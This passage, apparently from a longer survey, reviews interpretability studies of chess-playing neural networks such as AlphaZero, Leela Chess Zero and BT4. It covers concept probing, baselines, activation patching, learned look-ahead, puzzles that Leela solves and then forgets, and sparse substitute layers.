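An r² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and an r² of 0.75 means their squared errors add up to a quarter of what that guess would give. McGrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for every concept and layer, and for versions of the network saved at different points during a million training steps.

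For many concepts, probe scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly over the early layers and levelled off by about layer 10. The pattern was most striking for Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other evaluations of a position. From 64,000 steps onwards, the probe predicted this score with an r² above 0.75 by layer 10. A second training run gave similar results.

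AlphaZero is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) instead probed Leela Chess Zero networks, using almost the same design. They tested eight concepts at 12 points in training and got graphs very similar to AlphaZero's. Leela's network first came to represent whether the player was in check, and soon afterwards threats to either queen. They give no statistic for the similarity, but the result makes it unlikely that the original findings were peculiar to one company's network.

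### What the baselines rule out

The bishop pair shows why a high score can mean very little. AlphaZero's input already marks the squares where each side has bishops, so counting the player's bishops gives the right answer in nearly every game. Finding the same information in layer 10 would therefore reveal little.

McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained each probe on the raw input. If a probe scores much higher inside the network, it could not read the concept as easily from the board. Some concepts failed this test. For example, one side's piece count was easy to read both throughout the network and from the input.

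They also probed the network before training, when its weights were random. Even in a random network, each layer turns the 7,616 numbers of the input into 16,384 new ones, some of which might by chance make a concept easier to detect. Scores for most concepts were low here too, so the later rise must come from training.

Finally, McGrath and colleagues replaced the concept values with random numbers to check that the probes were not just separating arbitrary positions. The probes scored zero everywhere. This check is limited, because even a powerful probe can't predict fresh random numbers for positions it has not seen. The result mainly rules out mistakes in the testing, such as using the same positions for training and testing. It can't show that a probe is too simple to work out a real concept by itself, and the raw-input baseline is more useful for that.

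### Easier to read, but not new

The position on the board already determines the value of every concept, so the network cannot be creating information about a concept when r² rises from one layer to the next. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory that processing a signal can lose information about its source but never add any. McGrath and colleagues compare the situation to an encrypted picture, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder for people to understand.

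A layer can make information available to a linear probe even when the layer's inputs already determined it. The "exclusive or" of A and B is an example. If all four combinations of A and B are equally common, the best linear prediction from A and B is always 1/2, which has an r² of 0. If a layer adds a unit called "both", which is 1 only when A and B are both 1, then A + B − 2 × both equals the exclusive or, and r² rises to 1.

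McGrath and colleagues connect r² to predictive V-information, which measures how much information an observer with limited abilities can extract from a signal. If the observer can use only linear formulas, this quantity is proportional to the best achievable r². The score therefore depends on both the probe and the network, and a low score does not prove that a concept is absent.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained a network to compress chess positions into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the positions, which it eventually did almost perfectly. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen, although the numbers must still have contained that information for the reconstruction to work. A small neural network used as a probe detected the queen more accurately.

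### Predicting the network's evaluation

Probes show that concepts are readable but not how they relate to the network's outputs. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried to predict the output of the value head from human concepts alone, with the formula

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1, a certain loss, and 1, a certain win.

They first used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the value of each piece in pawns. After 128,000 training steps, these values had come close to the ones people commonly use (about 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), though nobody had given those to AlphaZero.

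They then used six broader concepts from Stockfish. Material and space were the first to help predict the evaluation, at 2,000 training steps. King safety, mobility and threats began to help after 8,000 steps and became much more important from 32,000, about when many concepts became readable inside the network. Imbalance, which covers cases like two bishops against a bishop and a knight, hardly mattered.

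This regression uses only the network's outputs, so it can't show that AlphaZero calculates its evaluation from these concepts. King safety could receive a large weight because it correlates with something else the network computes.

The other evidence came from Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, who looked at games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of material, while the version from 32,000, which won all 100 games between the two, had a solid one. He found the version from 64,000 steps better at king safety in unbalanced positions, and the version from 128,000 much better at judging which attacks would succeed. This roughly matches the order in the regression. It is one person's judgement, but it is fairly independent because he looked at the games before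 seeing the other results.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before slower, positional play. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had the versions play from ten tactical and ten positional openings. From 32,000 to 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points (the usual measure of playing strength) in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. From 64,000 to 128,000, it gained 152 and 123. The differences fit Kramnik's view, but they are small.

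### Where the match with human concepts breaks down

AlphaZero's agreement with Stockfish on "threats", such as undefended pieces and pawn advances that attack larger pieces, rose and then fell as AlphaZero became stronger. Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. If AlphaZero were simply learning human chess, its agreement with Stockfish's concepts should rise during training and then stay high.

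The sparse probe may have failed because AlphaZero judges the importance of threats differently from Stockfish, or because it spreads the information over too many activations for the probe to pick up. McGrath and colleagues could still read more specific threats accurately, including whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. This suggests that the network represents threats but doesn't add them up the way Stockfish does. Stockfish is also only one version of human chess knowledge, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it was arbitrary.

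Some disagreements between the probe and Stockfish are easier to explain. McGrath and colleagues looked at the test positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches further during a series of captures, so its scoring function does not need to account for how the exchange ends. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so it is more useful for its network to predict the outcome.

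The later layers are a bigger problem for the claim that AlphaZero's chess resembles human chess. Since most scores level off by about layer 10, the second half of the network must be choosing moves or computing things that are not among the human concepts. McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which does not need named concepts, to split each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns. They could interpret some of these, including one in layer 3 that seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, but they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. The method may be partly to blame, since 36 could be the wrong number, but they say their results are far from a complete understanding of AlphaZero.

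AlphaZero also learned to play differently in separate training runs. The Ruy Lopez opening begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. Black's two main replies are the Berlin Defence, 3…Nf6, and the more traditional 3…a6. Many players now consider them equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and recorded the probability the policy head gave each reply without search.

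| Training run | Berlin Defence (3…Nf6) | 3…a6 | 3…Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

If the moves are equally good, either preference is reasonable, but it is odd that each network favours one so strongly. McGrath and colleagues probed two of the runs and found similar concept scores. If the scores are similar across all four, knowing which human concepts a network contains would not be enough to predict its choice here. A correct explanation of why one network plays the Berlin Defence might not apply to another.

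AlphaZero's opening play also developed differently from that of humans. It began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and gradually narrowed them down, whereas recorded human games began with an overwhelming preference for 1.e4 and became more varied over five centuries.

### Objections to probing

The most common objection is that a probe finds only correlations. For example, players who still have both bishops tend to have more of their other pieces too, so a bishop-pair probe could score well partly by detecting how many pieces are left. Testing it on new positions would not expose this, because the two are correlated there as well. McGrath and colleagues concede that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it. They also say that no value of r² marks a concept as definitely present.

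It is hard to change one concept alone by changing the position on the board. Suppose a queen is pinned between its king and an enemy rook that can capture it. Moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so a researcher cannot change "the queen can be captured" without also changing "the king is in check". Later studies avoided this by changing the activations directly, but McGrath and colleagues had worried that doing so could push the network into states it never reaches in play.

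Pálsson and Björnsson tested how well probe scores indicate that a concept matters. They retrained Stockfish's newer evaluation function, a small neural network, without any positions where only one side had the bishop pair. They did the same for a pair of knights. Their probes read the two concepts almost equally well from the regular network. But after 9,000 games against that network, the version trained without the bishop-pair positions was 21.7 Elo points weaker, and the version trained without the knight-pair positions only 10.0. Across six concepts, the linear probe's accuracy correlated at 0.69 with this loss of strength. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, one of the baselines for AlphaZero, did not improve the correlation. Six concepts is a small sample, and removing positions could also keep the network from learning other useful things, as Pálsson and Björnsson point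 out.

Another objection is that the results depend on which positions are used. McGrath and colleagues used the same human games throughout so that a change in scores would reflect a change in the network, but human games have their own regularities. For example, one unit in AlphaZero's first layer receives information only from e4 and the squares next to it, yet its activity is correlated with rooks on a1 and a8, because the pattern it responds to occurs mostly in the opening, before those rooks have moved. A probe trained on human games also might not work in the stranger positions that AlphaZero reaches against itself. Researchers can use self-play positions instead, as *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) did for small chess boards, where no database of human games exists. This removes the human bias, but the results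 then depend on how the program tends to play.

Probing also finds only the concepts that people test for. McGrath and colleagues accept that their method could miss anything outside their list and bias their picture of AlphaZero towards what is on it. This matters for a superhuman player, whose advantage may come from concepts that nobody has named. Discovering new concepts requires other methods.

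### From standard chess to Chess960

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's concepts still hold up in unfamiliar positions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they probed a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. It plays much worse at Chess960, where the pieces on the back row are shuffled at the start, which makes memorised openings useless but leaves the strategic ideas the same.

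Lomasov and colleagues chose six of these concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where pawns support a knight. They took standard chess examples from an existing test suite, and experts labelled 240 new Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The researchers then trained three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network.

Probes trained on standard chess usually did worse on Chess960. The best method's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts (guessing would give 50%), but only from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall drop as 10–20%, but across all six concepts and three methods it averages 7.6 percentage points and never exceeds 12. They conclude that the model relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. That may be right, but the probes were trained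 only on standard positions, so they could have learned the regularities of standard chess even if the model's concepts were more general.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from up to 85% in the early layers to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift from human concepts towards "alien" ones. In AlphaZero, by contrast, most scores rose with depth and then levelled off, although a few, including the one for threats, peaked early and fell. McGrath and colleagues suggested that in those cases the network may use the information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

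Lomasov and colleagues also report no results for the raw input, an untrained network or random labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy in the early layers comes from the model. If a probe could do as well on the board itself, the high scores in layer 2 would be little evidence of what the model had learned. The dataset was also small. Their most flexible probe, a small neural network that takes a whole layer as input, was the least accurate, which suggests that it had too few examples to learn from.

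*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) provides the missing baselines for one concept in the same model. A linear probe on the model's activations identified pins against the king much better than probes trained on the raw board, on an untrained model, or with random labels. This is good evidence that the model learned to represent pins, though pushing its activations along the pin direction rarely changed the move it recommended.

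## Testing whether a chess network uses what it encodes

As the pin direction suggests, a concept can be readable in a network without having much effect on its moves. To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the encoded information and check that the move changes as their explanation predicts.

### How information can be readable but idle

For example, a probe could read A perfectly from the "copy of A" unit in the made-up exclusive-or network, even though swapping the unit's value has no effect.

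A probe can find information in a trained network that doesn't affect its choice of move. Suppose a layer has two activations, x and y, and the next layer computes 3x + 0y. If y is 1 when a queen is pinned and 0 otherwise, a probe will detect pinned queens perfectly, even though changing y doesn't affect the next layer's output. The information might also be a by-product of some other calculation, or affect only the value head. A probe can also combine activations in a way that no later layer does.

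A network may use information even if intervening on it doesn't change the network's output. The network may store a second copy elsewhere, or use the information only in certain positions.

### Choosing puzzles and spoiling them

Research on whether chess networks use what they encode began with Jenner and colleagues' study of Leela. They asked whether the network looks ahead, meaning that it represents moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its current move. They switched off Leela's external search, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single pass through the network. They deliberately defined look-ahead broadly. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said the team would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for less.

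In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black can only capture it with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file towards Black's king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

Leela's policy head scores a move using the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. If the network stores future moves in the same way, the activations for h4 should contain information about the rook's checkmate while the network is still choosing the knight move.

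Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded best line. Many of these can be solved with simple rules of thumb, so the researchers filtered them using a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 weights, less than 1% of Leela's total. They dropped a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. They also dropped it if the weak network gave the opponent's reply less than 50%, because an uncertain reply would leave no single third move to look for. Of the remaining puzzles, they kept only those where Leela gave at least 50% to each of the solver's moves. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

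Activation patching also needs a second, "corrupted" version of each puzzle. A program made a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. Jenner and colleagues kept those in which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's rating of that move hardly fell. They discarded any that made the position much better for the solver, since these might just offer a better move. From the rest, they picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. They wanted changes that affect Leela's output for reasons the weak network doesn't detect. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, where a pawn would block the rook's check.

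### Three lines of evidence

Jenner and colleagues first patched one square at a time, copying its activations from the corrupted position into the run on the original. They measured the damage by the fall in the log odds of the correct move:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability. In the knight puzzle, patching h6 did the most damage in an early layer, h4 became important in the middle layers, and g6 dominated in the late layers. The first and last of these are unsurprising. At the start, h6 is the only square that differs between the two positions, and at the end, the policy head reads the knight move partly from g6. But nothing in the design of the network makes h4 important.

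The pattern held across the whole set. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched the 61 other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's landing square. The most damaging of these reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

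The second test concerned how information moves from h4 to g6. Each attention head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of the 64 squares, which set how much information moves from the first square to the second. When Jenner and colleagues patched Leela's 360 heads one by one, a head in layer 12, labelled L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight linked the third move's landing square to the first move's. They then set this weight to zero, which in the knight puzzle cuts the link from h4 to g6.

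Cutting the link lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. The effect was much larger than that of deleting the head's other 4,095 weights together. That is striking for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, though in most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5.

A related experiment affected more puzzles. Some of Leela's heads have weights that follow the legal moves of a particular piece, and Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the heads for the piece that makes the third move, they cut the links from the square where it lands. In the knight puzzle, this would mean cutting the rook heads' links from h4, except the one to d4, where the rook starts. The experiment used only puzzles that continue past the third move. In 60% of them, the log odds fell by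 at least 1.5, while cutting links in the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect.

The third line of evidence is a probe that predicts the third move. It takes the first move's landing square as given and scores each square y as a possible landing square for the third:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6)

Here h_y and h_g6 are the activations for square y and for g6, and U and V are learned matrices that each reduce 768 activations to a list of 32 numbers. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. For example, if the lists had two numbers each, (2, 1) for h4 and (2, 1) for g6 would give h4 a score of 5. If one other square scored 1 and the remaining 62 scored 0, the standard conversion to probabilities would give h4 about 70%. A second probe of the same form predicts where the piece starts, which is d4 in this puzzle.

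The probe for the landing square was right 92% of the time after layer 12 on puzzles it had not seen. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights, so most of the first probe's accuracy comes from Leela's training.

The probe is the most direct evidence that Leela encodes the third move, but it doesn't show whether Leela uses that information. The interventions show that something on the third move's square affects Leela's choice, but concluding that it is the third move takes some interpretation. Jenner told Filan much the same, and said that with only the probe he would be worried about any claim about the mechanism.

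### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. It labeled puzzles by where the moves land, giving each new square the next digit. The knight puzzle is a 112 because Black captures on the knight's square and the rook lands on a different one. In a 123, all three moves land on different squares.

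The effects depended heavily on this pattern. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the solver gives up a second piece, but hardly any in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move captures the piece that has just moved. The third move showed a matching order, with the strongest effect for 112, a weaker one for 123 and the weakest for 122. L12H12 also carried information to the first move's square from the fifth move's square and, to a small extent, from the seventh's. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network reuses similar mechanisms for different distances into the future.

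The seventh move seems close to the limit. Cruz used a looser test of difficulty for seven-move puzzles because there were so few, and collected about 2,200. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. The count includes both players' moves, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth, including the one the network is about to play.

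Cruz also found information that probes can read but the network may not use. Probes predicted the opponent's moves accurately, but patching the squares where only those moves land had no clear effect. Cruz suggests that the network may use this information indirectly. Jenner and colleagues had seen the same lack of effect for the second move, but proposed a different reason. A knight sacrifice that works against Black's best reply doesn't become a worse move if the network no longer encodes that reply.

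### Whether patching creates unnatural activations

After h4 is patched, the network's activations for h4 come from one position and those for the other 63 squares come from another. The activations for h6 still indicate an empty square, while those for h4 come from a position in which the rook's check may be blocked. No real position produces this combination, so the network might be reacting to the contradiction.

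Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching can produce activations outside a network's natural range. Suppose the natural activations are pairs of numbers within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that repeated patching of this kind eventually leaves the natural range unless that range is shaped like a box, and they found that three common intervention methods also produce activations outside it.

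Activations outside the natural range can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. They are a problem if they switch on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, especially if that pathway produces the behaviour the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure from the natural range matters depends on the researcher's claim.

In the Leela study, patching other squares also mixed two positions, and cutting 4,095 weights disturbed a head far more than cutting one, but both did less damage. Jenner told Filan that equally large interventions at random places in the network had basically no effect. These comparisons make general damage an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a hidden pathway that responds specifically to h4. Jenner and colleagues do not measure how far the patched activations were from natural ones, which would be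 a useful check.

### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

A commenter on Jenner's post about the study, p.b., accepted the results but disputed the interpretation. According to p.b., the network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, the king can't escape to g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching h4 would hurt its performance too, but it would have learned about this one type of attack rather than a general way of working through moves.

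Jenner replied that the two are ends of a continuous range. A network might learn the pattern for these exact squares, for any king in a corner, for all rook checkmates, or for any piece trapped in a similar way. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. His main evidence for some generality was that the same attention heads matter in a broad range of positions, and Cruz's results on later moves support this. But Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

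The commenter also proposed a test that would remove one type of attack from the data used to train a network to recognise forced checkmates, but leave it in the data used to train it to choose moves. A network that looks ahead should still recognise checkmates that use this attack, since it can follow its own moves to the end. Jenner thought that if the type of attack was narrow, a network would probably pass even without looking ahead, because the checkmate and move predictions would share most of the network. They did not run the experiment or agree on what its result would mean.

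Nobody has described the network's algorithm, which Jenner and colleagues list as their first limitation. The network might start from the checkmate on h4 and work backward to the knight move that must come first, or it might start from the knight move and check what could follow. Jenner told Filan that the experiments do not distinguish between these.

The missing algorithm also limits how well the study meets the standard of use. If the network uses the third move, damaging that information should weaken its preference for the correct first move, and it does. A stricter test would be to replace the encoded rook move with a different future move and predict which first move the network would then prefer. Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction often harmed play, but that random changes to the activations did similar harm. Adding a direction has made AlphaZero solve more puzzles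 of a chosen kind, but Jenner had no result in which adding one made Leela switch to another particular move. So the evidence that the third move is encoded and the evidence that its square matters come from separate experiments, and nobody has shown that the network uses the same information that the probe reads.

### Following one line or comparing several

Jenner and colleagues distinguish look-ahead from search, which involves comparing different lines of play. A network could follow a single promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line turns out badly. Jenner regards this as look-ahead but arguably not search. All the experiments in the original study used puzzles with one clearly best line, so they could not show that the network compares lines.

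Cruz tested Leela on puzzles where it gave two first moves at least a 30% probability each. Each first move also had to lead to a clear reply and a clear third move, and the solver's four squares across the two lines had to be different. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified, and the groups with reported patching results contained between 36 and 111 puzzles. Patching the first square of the alternative line made Leela more likely to choose the main line, and patching the third square often did too. Patching the main line's squares had the reverse effect. Cruz concludes that the network considers several possible lines.

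This suggests that future squares from both lines affect the choice, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. The policy head's probabilities have to add up to 1, so if two moves start at 50% each and patching lowers the score of one by 1, the other rises to 73% with its own score unchanged. A network that assessed each move separately would therefore give the same result. In these puzzles, L12H12 also seemed to carry information within each line, with little passing between them.

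Jenner described a more telling experiment to Filan, on positions where two first moves each lead to checkmate. Disrupting either move left Leela's evaluation high, but disrupting both made it fall by more than the two separate effects combined. We would expect this if the network recognises that either move is enough to win. But the team tried the experiment on only a few puzzles they had set up themselves, and never published it because they could not find a rigorous way to test it on many.

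### How far the selected puzzles can carry the claim

The filters favour look-ahead by design. Jenner and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles and did not tune them on the results. However, Jenner recalls in a post that their early results on ordinary puzzles were noisy, often with small effects, and became "instantly cleaner" once they discarded the puzzles that a weak network could solve. Filtering like this is a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but it makes the average effects a poor guide to how often the mechanism matters.

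Filtering also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the final set, up from 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%, where cutting the single link in L12H12 did less damage than cutting the other 4,095 links. The evidence about that link therefore comes mostly from sacrifices like the one on g6.

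Even among the selected puzzles, some showed no effect. Jenner told Filan that the team had looked at some of these and could explain each one away, but he admitted that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers. He guesses that some look-ahead always happens, but that simpler rules often determine the move without it.

Selecting puzzles that Leela solves seems to have mattered less. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated all three analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network finds in an intermediate layer and then overrides. The patterns were similar, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects and probe accuracy reached at most 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

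None of this undermines the narrower claim that Leela's choice of move depends on the squares of future moves in some difficult positions, but it counts against treating look-ahead as a general account of how the network plays. Jenner concedes that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game.

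## How much of the behaviour an explanation covers

Look-ahead doesn't always decide Leela's move, even in the difficult positions where it is easiest to find. An explanation can describe a real mechanism correctly and still predict the wrong move if another part of the network outweighs that mechanism. So it also matters how much an explanation covers: how many inputs it predicts the output for, and how much of the network's computation it accounts for.

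### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues looked for puzzles where Leela seems to find the solution partway through and then plays something else. They read out Leela's highest-probability move at every layer. For each layer, they ran the network normally up to that point, zeroed everything the later layers would add, and passed the result to the policy head. They kept the later layers' rescaling steps because the policy head normally receives activations that have been through them. This gives the move probabilities Leela would have if it stopped at that layer.

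The policy head was trained to read only the last layer, so its output for earlier layers could be meaningless. As a check, Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play against each other. The ratings rose from 993 at layer 5 to 1,082 at layer 10 and 1,670 at layer 13, and the full network reached 2,268. The preferred move often changes between layers. In one puzzle that Leela solves, the winning knight sacrifice becomes the top choice at layer 6, falls behind a queen check at layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12, and still ends with a probability of 88%.

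A puzzle counts as forgotten if the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. Leela must also give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones have been played, which suggests that it can solve the rest of the line. Using filters much like those in the original look-ahead study, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. A prediction that Leela always plays the correct first move would be wrong on 27% of these puzzles. The puzzles are hard, so this figure is not an error rate for ordinary play.

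The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them Leela plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half end in checkmate.

### Whether look-ahead found the forgotten solutions

Look-ahead seems to work normally in most forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues patched the square where the third move lands. In 85.9% of the puzzles they tested, this did more damage than at least 95% of patches to random squares.

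But an intermediate layer could also have reached the right move by a rule of thumb, such as preferring captures. A better test is to cut the link in head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Sandmann and colleagues did this in 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still led at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 links. Also cutting a similar link in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. These percentages are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. Look-ahead therefore contributed to many of the solutions that Leela discards, but its contribution is unproven for more than half of these puzzles.

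In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chooses. These estimates come from separate runs of the network on the positions after each move, so they don't show that Leela had identified the correct move when it chose another. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average of 21.6% for a win and 36.3% for a loss. The value head usually rates the better position higher once the key move is on the board, but it doesn't predict the win while the policy head is choosing.

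### A preference for safe moves

To find out what overrides the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer favours. For concepts that Stockfish scores, such as king safety, they averaged the change in score that each legal move would make, weighted by the probability the layer gives that move. Suppose a layer gives 75% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 25% to one that reduces it by 40. Its average for king safety is then 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

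Sandmann and colleagues then steered Leela against this preference. The most effective intervention, at layer 13, made Leela less sensitive to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the direction and strength using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, not the forgotten ones. On that set, Leela solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

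This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that steering only uncovers solutions Leela had already found, because the same intervention also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, and 98.3% of the forgotten ones have solutions that start with a capture, check or sacrifice, so making Leela more aggressive should help even where it had found no solution. Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection by measuring how closely each Stockfish concept tracks such moves. Concepts that track them more closely tended to work better for steering, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicts.

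The last layer helps on more puzzles than it harms. Reading Leela's move from layer 13 instead would recover about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but lose about 5,500 of the solved ones. Leela's usual search, with 2,048 positions to examine, finds the correct move in 99.1% of forgotten puzzles. Training would have rewarded the correct move too, because it teaches the policy head to copy the results of search. Sandmann and colleagues think Leela learned a preference that works well in ordinary games and also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong.

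To predict the move, someone would therefore need to understand look-ahead, how strongly Leela favours safety in a given position, and how the network weighs safety against the line it has found. Sandmann and colleagues say they don't know how the network implements the preference for safety. They found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too, but ran the causal tests on only one network.

### Replacing every layer with sparse parts

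A more ambitious approach is to break down the whole network instead of looking for one mechanism. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for BT4, a newer Leela network. Each of BT4's 15 layers has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. For each of these 30 parts, Lin and colleagues trained a sparse substitute to produce the same output from the same input. Unlike sparse autoencoders, these substitutes imitate a step of the computation. Each one has 16,384 features, of which at most 30 are active on a square.

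Each substitute is fairly accurate on its own. It accounts for over 60% of the variation in the output of the part it replaces, and the average size of its error is less than 30% of the size of that output. The attention parts in the middle layers are the hardest to reproduce. Lin and colleagues do not report how well BT4 plays with all 30 substitutes in place, so these figures don't show whether the sparse version is behaviourally faithful. Errors in one layer change the input to the next, and they could cancel out or build up.

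To trace a decision, Lin and colleagues remove features from the original network one at a time and measure how the probability of a move changes. In their main example, they keep the 200 features with the largest effects and connect those that strongly affect each other. Because they work in the original network, the results don't depend on how well the substitutes play, but everything the features fail to capture still contributes to the output.

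In that example, White can checkmate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. BT4 solves 99.6% of such one-move puzzles, but here it gives the mate a probability of only 28.8% and ranks a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. Black's rook on f7 would defend h7 if a black knight on g7 were not in the way. One feature marks the squares that this rook covers, including g7 but not h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. This is stronger evidence than damaging the network's representation of a square and finding that the move gets worse, because they changed what the network represents in a specific way and the move probabilities changed as expected from the feature's label.

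Lin and colleagues' account of the mistake itself is less complete. Deleting the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%, about the same as removing the pawn from the board. They suggest that the pawn leads the network to treat White's queen as protected and the position as safe, which makes it less likely to move the queen. But steering against the feature they link to the queen's protection raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with almost 62 for deleting the pawn feature. The intermediate steps might matter more in combination, but the experiments do not show that. The pawn clearly causes the mistake, but most of the path from the pawn to the move is unexplained.

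The method also gives some evidence about look-ahead. In a puzzle with a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook checkmate on h4, features for rook attacks are active on h4 and affect the network's preference for the knight move. This links what the information represents to its effect more directly than the earlier patching and probing did, but only in one example.

### Labels and the choice of examples

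These accounts depend on how accurate the feature labels are. Lin and colleagues labelled features from their strongest activations, then wrote rules that a program could check. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active. If a feature is active on 100 squares and 90 of them fit the rule, its precision is 90%. If 300 squares fit the rule in total, its recall is 30%.

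| Label given to the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Square that the preferred move lands on | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

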